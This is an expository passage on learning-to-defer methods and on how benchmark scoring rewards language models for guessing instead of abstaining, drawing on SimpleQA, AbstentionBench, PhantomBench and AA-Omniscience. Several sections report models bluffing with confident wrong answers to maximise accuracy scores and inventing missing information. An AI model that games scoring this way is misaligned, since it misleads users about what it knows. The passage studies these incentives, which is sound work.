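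Mozannar and colleagues traced this to the way the 2020 loss penalises a network for not learning the label of a case it is going to defer. Suppose the expert is right, and the network gives the extra class a share of 0.98 and the right label a share of 0.01. Deferring is a perfectly good decision, but the loss is −log 0.01 − log 0.98, or about 4.6. The network can reduce this to 1.4 by dividing its share equally between deferring and the right label, so training uses up the model's limited capacity on cases that the expert already handles. Their replacement adds the two shares before taking the logarithm:

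−2 log( s(y) + 1[m = y] s(defer) ).

The loss in the example is now about 0.02. The network still has to learn the label if the expert is wrong, but if the expert is right, the network can either learn the label or defer.

This loss is realizable-consistent, meaning that if the chosen type of model includes a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. The guarantee covers linear models and common neural networks, though training may not reach the minimum. On synthetic data where a perfect linear pair existed, the system reached 97.9% accuracy with this loss, compared with 89.1% with the 2020 loss and 91.8% with the one-versus-all loss. A loss based on the original proposal by Madras and colleagues reached 99.2%, but came last on a simulated image task, at 55.0%. That loss is realizable-consistent but not consistent in the ordinary sense,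 and Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their own loss was both.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that the 2023 loss is Bayes-consistent. They derived a family of losses that includes it, and bounded how far a system can be from optimal when training stops short of the minimum. For the logarithmic version, if the surrogate loss is within ε of the lowest value that any function could reach, the system's error rate is within √(2ε) of the lowest possible. For example, a gap of 0.0002 guarantees an error rate within 2 percentage points of the best. The proof for the 2023 loss covers only the case where the cost of deferring is the expert's error. Another member of the family is both Bayes-consistent and realizable H-consistent for any cost, including a charge for the expert's time.

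### Tests with simulated experts and human labels

Mozannar and Sontag's main test with a simulated expert used CIFAR-10. The expert was perfect on the first k of the ten categories and guessed at random on the rest. The network alone reached 90.5% accuracy. Across different values of k, their loss gave a system accuracy about 1 point higher on average than comparing two separate confidences. The advantage was much larger with little data. With 2,000 training images and k = 5, their loss reached 70.1% and comparing confidences reached 62.3%. They attribute this partly to training one network instead of two. A network trained with the loss based on the proposal by Madras and colleagues learned never to defer, because it eventually fitted its training images perfectly and the expert, who still made mistakes on them, seemed to have nothing to add.

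They also used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels from crowdworkers for each of 10,000 images. To simulate an average person, they drew one of the workers' labels for each image. This simulated person was right 95.2% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. They trained on half of the images and tested on the other half. Another 50,000 training images had no human labels, so a separate model predicted where the person would have been wrong.

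The system trained with their loss was 96.3% accurate, about a point better than the person alone. A system that compared confidences was 95.1% accurate, no better than the person. However, the more accurate system labeled only 52% of the images itself, while the other labeled 79%. People would have had to label more than twice as many images to gain 1.2 points of accuracy, and the loss did not account for their time.

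Mozannar and colleagues later compared the methods on a wider range of tasks. The table gives system accuracy in percent for some of them. In the last column, the system defers when the model's own confidence is low, without predicting how well the expert will do.

| Task | Expert | 2023 loss | 2020 loss | One-versus-all | Two confidences | Model's confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | simulated, perfect on 5 categories | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 74.7 |
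| CIFAR-10H | human labels | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Very noisy photographs | human labels | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Hate speech | human labels | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Reoffending | human labels | 67.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| Collapsed lung on X-ray | human labels | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Airspace opacity on X-ray | human labels | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

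Modelling the expert clearly helped when the expert was simulated and its knowledge stopped abruptly at the sixth category. With human labels, using only the model's confidence came within 1.4 points of the 2023 loss on every task and was sometimes better. Real people's strengths may be less sharply divided, or harder to predict from the input. Mozannar and colleagues themselves recommend trying the comparison of two confidences first. On the hate speech and X-ray tasks, the answer counted as correct was the consensus of several annotators, and the expert was one of those annotators chosen at random. This probably makes the expert look better than an independent person would.

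Mao, Mohri and Zhong's 2024 experiments had similar results. Across six losses, including those from 2020, 2022 and 2023, system accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% for classifying hate speech and from 66.0% to 66.8% for predicting reoffending. With three runs per method, differences this small are weak evidence that the stronger guarantees matter in practice.

### Choosing between several experts

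With several experts, the optimal rule is to defer to the expert with the highest q(x) − c if that value is above p(x). *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extended the 2020 approach by adding a class for each expert. An expert's cost can combine a penalty for errors with a fixed charge for being consulted, so a specialist can cost more than a generalist.

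Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) then found losses that have both kinds of consistency for several experts. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes this as the most general analysis of its kind that its authors know of. Mao, Mohri and Zhong tested one of the losses with two simulated experts, each of whom knew a different 30% of the categories. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, training with this loss gave 96.1% accuracy, while two earlier losses gave 95.9% and 95.8%. But the model answered only 27% of the cases itself, compared with 65% and 79% under the earlier losses.

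Three systems with almost the same accuracy thus gave the experts 73%, 35% and 21% of the work. The experiment penalised deferral only when the expert was wrong. When both the model and an expert would be right, either choice gives zero system loss, so how the work is divided depends on details of the surrogate loss. Even a small penalty for consulting an expert would favour the model in such cases.

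*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) argues that putting labels and experts in the same set of shares causes problems as the number of experts grows. If the model is right with probability 0.9 and a single expert with probability 0.8, their ideal shares under the extended 2020 loss are 0.50 and 0.44. With seven identical copies of the expert added, the model's share falls to 0.12 and each expert's to 0.11. The best decision is the same, but the network has to detect a much smaller difference. Cases that many experts get right also have more influence on training. If six out of eight experts are right, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training, although it is probably an easy one.

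Crediting only one correct expert per case avoids the extra weight, but training then lowers the scores of the other correct experts, and a specialist who is rarely needed may never be chosen. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the label probabilities together and each expert's chance of being right separately. In their experiments, only this method remained stable as experts were added, and it beat the classifier alone on all three real datasets. The method is close to the original idea of comparing separate confidences, and it gives the classifier no particular incentive to specialise in what the experts do badly. That may matter little for a large network that can learn the whole task, but it would matter a great deal for the small model in the example with adults' and children's scans.

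### What the method needs in practice

Training a model to defer requires cases where both the right answer and the expert's decision are known. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the right answer from a consensus of at least three radiologists and the expert's decision from one outside that group, so each scan needs at least four readings. The CIFAR-10H experiment shows that the expert does not have to label every training case. The losses also depend only on whether the expert was right, which is easier to predict than the expert's exact answer.

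A deferral rule is reliable only if the expert stays as good as they were in the training data. A rule trained on one radiologist's decisions may send the wrong scans to a replacement, and even the same radiologist may read differently when given only difficult scans. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that the standard method assumes a fixed pool of experts, and studies what to do when the pool changes. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, in the hope that their common tendencies carry over to someone new. This would make the rule less dependent on one person, but it would also make less use of that person's particular strengths.

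The expert's time is also limited. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans a day and a radiologist who can read 100 of them. If more than 100 would benefit from a second reader, the best choice is the 100 with the largest difference between q and p, which may not be the scans on which the model is least confident. Mozannar and colleagues include a cap on deferrals in their exact solver. However, a cap on the average share of cases deferred does not prevent a queue on a busy morning.

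A model trained to complement an expert can also perform poorly on the cases it usually defers. If the radiologist is away, switching off deferral could give worse results than using an ordinary classifier. Mozannar and colleagues offer a version of their loss that also trains the classifier on every case, but this version lacks the realizable-consistency guarantee.

### When the expert is another model

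The expert in the system loss need not be a person. Mao and colleagues give the example of a language model that passes questions it is uncertain about to a larger or more specialised model. The expert's errors are then the second model's errors, and the consultation cost is the cost of running that model.

The same choice arises in routing queries between language models, where often all the models already exist and only the router, the rule that chooses between them, needs training. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) takes this as the standard setting. Each model has a loss on each query, and the router tries to choose the model with the lowest expected loss. If a small model is 80% likely to be right and has no usage penalty, while a large one is 95% likely to be right and has a penalty of 0.10, their expected losses are 0.20 and 0.15, so the query should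 go to the large model. On an easier query where the small model is 90% likely to be right, its expected loss is 0.10 and it should answer.

Several of the practical difficulties are smaller when the expert is a large model. A developer can run it on every training question instead of paying specialists to answer them, and its accuracy doesn't change with fatigue, although a new version can make the router out of date. The theory is incomplete, though. For routing between more than two existing models, the proof of realizable consistency by Mao and colleagues assumes that at most one of them is right on any case, but good language models often agree on the right answer.

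A system can have a high deferral rate without a person deciding anything, because it may defer to another model. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and each question goes wherever the expected loss is lowest. A small model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, so its expected loss is 0.20. A human specialist has a 96% chance, but consulting one adds 0.10 to the loss, for a total of 0.14, so the question goes to the specialist. Now add a larger model that has a 93% chance of being right and adds only 0.02 to the loss when consulted. Its expected loss is 0.09, so the question goes to the larger model instead, even though the specialist is still the most likely to be right.

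## Why accuracy scores favour guessing, and what stating the penalty changes

Learning to defer requires an expert and a cost for the expert's time. Most tests of language models have neither. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, then report the total as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Nature* article that this grading is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods confidently. They propose that each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer.

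### Why abstaining never maximises accuracy

Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Suppose a question has N possible answers, at least one of which is right. An abstention scores 0. Even if the model has no idea which answer is right, the probabilities it assigns to the N answers must add up to at least 1, so the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1/N. Giving that answer therefore has an expected score above 0 by the model's own estimate. The proof makes no assumption about the model's design, so it also covers models that can search the web. Such a model will know more answers, but when the search finds nothing, a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

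Guessing can raise accuracy a lot. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, each with four options. If it abstains on the other 40, its accuracy is 60%. If it guesses at random on them, its accuracy rises to about 70%, and it gives about 30 wrong answers without penalty. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that the multiple-choice tests MMLU and HellaSwag have this structure. On tests without listed options, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

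Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model might answer when its confidence is low, but not why it lacks the right answer. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot infer from other facts. After pretraining, the error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, since many facts seen once suggest many others never seen. The OpenAI preprint of the article gives the correction terms, which lower the bound from 20% to about 18% for 100 million training examples. The bound also assumes that the model's probabilities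 match those of the training text in a weak sense, as they tend to after pretraining. Later training can break this match by teaching the model to abstain.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a published rebuttal, argues that hallucination comes from the structure of the transformer, the design behind most language models. On this view, a transformer completes patterns in text instead of consulting facts, so changing the incentives would not eliminate hallucination. The OpenAI preprint gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but it doesn't address this argument because it isn't a transformer. It is a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

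A transformer's structure may explain why it produces a wrong answer, but it can still abstain instead of presenting that answer to the user. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, with almost the same accuracy, because it abstained more often.

### Ten influential benchmarks

In an OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gives even minimal credit for "I don't know". The ten include GPQA (difficult science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench (software repairs, checked by running tests). The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" response containing invented facts. Several of the other benchmarks also use a language model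 as the grader, so a convincing bluff may sometimes earn the point.

Ten tests are a small sample, but Ravikumar found that four other well-known tests also give no credit for declining to answer. Adding a separate test for hallucination may not help much if developers still care about all the others. If caution lowers a model's score by 3 points on each of nine accuracy tests and raises it by 20 points on a tenth, its average still falls. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the benchmarks that developers already use are scored.

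### Stating the penalty in the question

Some school examinations deduct marks for wrong answers and explain this in the instructions. The OpenAI preprint mentions several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. An open rubric does the same for a language model. At a threshold of 75%, for example, the question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint misprints the 3-point penalty as 2.) At a threshold of 0, the instruction would be to make a best guess.

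The rubric can instead offer the equivalent reward, t, for abstaining. Some of the prompts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a test of open language models, tell the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and that an abstention will count as 75% correct. To convert from a penalty to a reward, we add L to every score and divide by 1 + L. The average scores are therefore related by

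score with reward t = t + (1 − t) × score with penalty L.

The two systems therefore always rank models in the same order. The table shows the scores of gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini under both systems, in points per 100 questions, calculated from OpenAI's SimpleQA figures.

| Penalty L | gpt-5-thinking-mini, penalty | o4-mini, penalty | gpt-5-thinking-mini, reward | o4-mini, reward | Always abstaining, reward |
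|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 48 | 24.5 | 50 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 61 | 24.8 | 75 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 | 68.8 | 24.9 | 90 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. The reward version keeps scores between 0 and 100, which can be misleading because they look more like ordinary accuracy. At L = 3, for example, a score of 61 is lower than the 75 points a model would get by abstaining on every question.

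The table applies the penalties to answers that the models gave without being told of any penalty, which makes it a closed rubric. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a closed rubric to test commercial systems that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for an error but doesn't tell the systems, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold.

Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the penalty because, when it is unstated, no single model can be best at every threshold unless it is always right. A model that often abstains does worse than one that often guesses when wrong answers carry no penalty (L = 0), but better when the penalty is high (L = 9). If the penalty is stated, the same model can guess in the first case and abstain in the second. They call this behavioural calibration: the model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains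 when it is below. An auditor could check that at least 75% of the answers are right at a threshold of 75%, and at least 90% at a threshold of 90%. A model that answered only its easiest questions would also pass, so the auditor needs to check coverage too, which is the share of questions the model answers.

People rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, which limits what an open rubric can measure. A high score shows that a model can decline to answer when told the penalty for an error, but not what it will do when someone just asks how long they have to file a legal claim. A company can put a threshold in the instructions it gives the model before each conversation, but someone has to choose the number. The OpenAI preprint concedes that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, and that the thresholds in a test may be somewhat arbitrary.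 Developers would still need closed-rubric tests to see how a model behaves by default.

Many good answers are neither a full answer nor an abstention. The preprint uses Adam Kalai's birthday as an example. A model that replied "sometime in autumn" would be correct, and more helpful than one that abstained or invented a date, but the reply fits none of the grader's three categories. The scoring also treats every error as equally bad, and a long biography with one false sentence would count as wrong. The preprint acknowledges these problems and calls the three categories "a false trichotomy", though it considers them better than two. Ravikumar, who proposes similar scoring, applies it only to questions with discrete answers and leaves open how to score partial answers.

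Penalties also increase the effect of mistakes in the answer key on scores. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions. If each error caused the grader to mark a right answer wrong, a perfect model would have an accuracy of about 94% but a score of 35% at L = 9. Benchmark designers would need to fix such errors before using high penalties.

### The SimpleQA experiment

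Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty would give developers a reason to adopt a known remedy for hallucination. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The experiment's code gives each model the questions under different instructions about abstaining, then resamples the results to check whether the differences could be due to chance.

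The remedy was a consistency check, which compares a model's answers to the same question and treats disagreement as a sign of guessing. In an example from the OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A consistency check would catch this, but it is less reliable when a model keeps making the same mistake. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered only "2" or "3" in ten attempts, so two wrong answers would often agree.

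The check reduced errors but lowered ordinary accuracy. With the rubric stated, it raised the score at every penalty. If, for example, the check withholds 4 right answers and 20 wrong ones out of 100, accuracy falls by 4 points, because the wrong answers were already worth nothing. With a penalty of L = 1, the score rises by 20 − 4 = 16 points, and with L = 3 it rises by 60 − 4 = 56. A developer would therefore leave the check out to lead an accuracy ranking, but include it to lead a ranking with penalties.

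Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. This means fewer than 75% of their answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. These scores depend on how hard the questions are, so a model that scores below zero on SimpleQA could do well on an easier test at the same penalty.

Stating the rubric reversed the ranking of two smaller OpenAI models. On ordinary accuracy, GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% and the older o4-mini scored 20.6%. With the rubric stated, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. We would expect this if GPT-5-mini had been withholding guesses that were sometimes right, while o4-mini was already answering almost everything. When an accuracy test doesn't explain its scoring, a model can thus score low because it is cautious rather than because it knows less. The 1.6-point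 gap with the rubric stated is small, though, and the 5.8-point rise in GPT-5-mini's own score is stronger evidence.

The experiment shows that open rubrics would reward developers for adopting a consistency check, but not that developers would adopt one. They also have to consider the cost of generating several answers to each question and whether customers will tolerate more abstentions. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower SimpleQA accuracy, so developers do sometimes accept a lower accuracy score in return for fewer errors.

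Ravikumar says rewards act in three places: the training signal, the choice of which model to release, and the decision about how to use it in a product. Changing a benchmark mainly affects the choice of model, and affects training only when developers also train on it. He argues that changing benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong for hallucination in everyday use, since he also says that training models to be honest has already narrowed the gap without changes to the main benchmarks.

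### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Models may ignore a penalty stated in the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points on three sets of science and mathematics questions. The models almost never abstained, even when one error cancelled out a hundred right answers, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

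The models' confidence did contain useful information. Wang and colleagues applied the threshold L/(1 + L) to each model's reported confidence themselves, withholding any answer whose confidence fell below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 or more. After adjusting for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Every model still scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. The rule was right, but the models were too confident for it to work well. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% on questions that it often got wrong.

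Training can address this limitation. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to abstain more as the stated threshold rises. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to get a similar effect from the prompt alone, with no training on the payoffs. They asked the model to report its confidence, stated the points for each outcome and added five short principles about honesty and responsibility, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, so answering is better only if the chance of being right is above 70%.

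Zong and colleagues used PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess so they could count the right answers it had withheld. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% |
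| I-CALM without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| I-CALM without confidence | 25% | 26% |
| I-CALM without principles | 68% | 42% |

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered about 20% of all questions wrongly, down from about 52%, and 36% correctly, down from 45%. The improvement came mainly from withholding bad answers, since the error rate changed only modestly when Zong and colleagues also counted the model's best guesses. Asking the model for its confidence seems to have kept it from abstaining too often; without that request, it answered only a quarter of the questions.

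Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved their measure of well-targeted abstention by an average of 28.7% compared with withholding the same share of answers, chosen for their low stated confidence. But results varied widely across the three models. The measure was 78% higher for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and 16% higher for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 8% lower for GPT-5 mini, for which a cut-off on stated confidence would have worked better.

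GPT-5 mini also didn't use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moves the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to above 99%, but the error rate among answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When Zong and colleagues instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points, the error rate fell to 28.5%, so the model responded more to the reward than to the penalty. But with 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, it should never have answered, and it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right.

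Two rubrics can have the same threshold in theory and still lead a model to behave differently, so a benchmark designer choosing between a penalty and an equivalent reward would need to test both wordings.

Even the main version of I-CALM scored poorly under its own payoffs. GPT-5 mini was right on about 64% of the questions it answered, below the 70% needed to make answering worthwhile, and averaged about 0.34 points per question. Abstaining every time would have earned 0.40, and plain permission to say "I don't know" earned about 0.45. Plain permission is less suitable as a general solution because its effect varies so much between models. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%.

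## What tests of language models find, and how much rankings reward abstention

Some questions should not be answered, however much the model knows. Stating a penalty helps with these questions only if the model recognizes them. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets to test whether models do. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17 in which models should abstain on at least some questions. They made the other three by cutting necessary information out of well-known mathematics and science tests, so that a word problem about a baker's prices and sales might keep only its last line, "How much did she earn?" The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones, and covers six reasons for not answering.

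| Reason | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists | What did Homer look like? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Einstein win two Nobel Prizes? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is jazz better than opera? |
| Underspecified context | The situation lacks a necessary detail | My dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much do I give her? |
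| Underspecified intent | The question has several possible meanings | When did the Giants last win? |

Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly. A model gets credit for admitting ignorance, pointing out a false premise, expressing uncertainty or asking for missing information, such as a dog's weight. Asking for the weight is closer to escalation, since the model could answer once it had the number.

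### Scoring abstention on unanswerable questions

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, so over-abstention lowers it. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a model abstains on 60 of the unanswerable ones and 10 of the answerable ones. Its recall is 0.60, its precision is 60/70, or 0.86, and its F1 is 0.71. A model that abstained on everything would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, only slightly lower. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because the models they tested generally had high precision. Recall would be a misleading measure for a model trained to score well on the benchmark, because the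 model could raise it by abstaining indiscriminately.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family made almost no difference. More accurate models tended to abstain better on the incomplete mathematics problems but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training.

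A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

### The effect of training for reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were made from. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. After this training, the models were 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they were worse even on mathematics and science, where the training had raised accuracy. When a problem lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the problem.

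Giving s1.1 more time to reason raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models partly distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but don't explicitly abstain on the unsolvable ones.

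The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, published a copy after each stage of training, which gives a clue about the cause. Recall mostly improved while the model learned from example responses and from people's preferences, though not for questions with missing context. It then fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this reward encourages definite answers. If every training problem has a checkable answer, abstaining is never the better choice during training.

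A system prompt describing when to abstain improved recall for both kinds of model, with little loss of precision. Reasoning training had therefore not removed the ability to abstain. The 24% figure also comes from only two pairs of models, both now old.

### Questions about things that do not exist

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about 62,411 made-up terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones to make new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and papers. A few of the rest may still refer to real things, since the collection is incomplete and ends in 2023.

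The test needs no answer key, because any information about an invented thing is false. Jung and Gonen therefore count every response that isn't an abstention as a hallucination. Across six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the average hallucination rate was 16.2% when the models were asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. Asking what something means implies that it exists, and the models tended to accept that implication. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrongly accepted 2.8% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained the meaning of 35%.

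Neither size nor specialisation consistently improved abstention. In the Qwen 3 family, abstention generally improved up to 14 billion parameters and then got worse at 32 billion. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But a medical version of Mistral hallucinated more often than the original (76% against 67%), as did a legal version on legal terms (90% against 64%).

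Reasoning models had high hallucination rates here too, although Jung and Gonen did not compare each one with the model it came from. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. When asked what invented terms meant, it hallucinated 55% of the time at the low reasoning setting and 41% at the medium one. These rates count only finished responses, and at the medium setting the model often ran out of space before answering.

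Few people ask about invented things, so the benchmark matters mainly if it predicts how models behave on real but obscure subjects. It does so fairly well. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented things had a correlation of 0.76 with abstention on rare real things, but only 0.32 with abstention on common ones.

The three models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real, common ones. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained false information about something related.

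*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of real things and the links between them, shows how abstention can reduce errors without reducing correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. They abstained on the rest, about 31% for Llama and less than 3% for Gemma. Llama's selective risk was therefore about 44%, compared with 60% for Gemma.

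Other models abstained much more on this test. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each abstained on about half of the questions, and GPT-OSS 20B abstained on 56%, even though it readily explained invented terms in PhantomBench. A model's abstention rate on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models also tell the user where to find reliable information when they abstain. That would be more useful than just "I don't know" and would bring abstention closer to deferral, but the benchmark's three categories give no extra credit for it.

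### Net score and hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience has more influence on how people compare models than the research tests AbstentionBench and PhantomBench. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 difficult factual questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The models work without web search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

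A grading model sorts the responses into c right, p partly right, i wrong and a abstentions. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, is

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

The score runs from −100 to 100 and uses an error penalty of L = 1. This puts the correctness threshold at 50%, but the prompt doesn't include that threshold. A model that took "only if confident" to mean 90% sure would follow the instruction but lose points by abstaining when it was between 50% and 90% sure.

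The hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a),

which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not right. It differs from selective risk, which divides the wrong answers by the number of questions answered, and from the PhantomBench measure of the same name.

The net score and the hallucination rate can rank two models in opposite orders. A model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones has a net score of 80 and a hallucination rate of 100%, because it abstained on none of the questions it failed to answer correctly. A model with 10 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 81 abstentions has a net score of 1 and a hallucination rate of 10%. Most users would prefer the first model, which is wrong in one answer out of ten, to the second, which is wrong in almost half of its answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, the first model may even be right never to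 abstain, because it should answer every question if it is 90% sure of each answer.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the 36 models, at 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. By those figures, it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones, for a net score of about −6. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, at 4.8. Only two other models scored above zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

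The hallucination rate is most useful for comparing models that know about the same amount. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, the highest at launch. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and a net score just above zero, while GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and a net score of about −10.

### How the results changed in a year

Scores rose quickly. Artificial Analysis lists later results on the original questions on its *AA-Omniscience* page and results for the revised version of October 2026 on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

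| Results | Best net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| Original questions, later in 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| Version 1.1 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

The last row is not comparable with the other two. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new set, but Claude Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46. A difference of a few points across versions can therefore come from the questions alone. The grading model also changed between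 the launch and version 1.1.

MiniCPM5-1B, which once had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, has only about a billion parameters. A model that small can store few of the facts tested, so it probably achieved that rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

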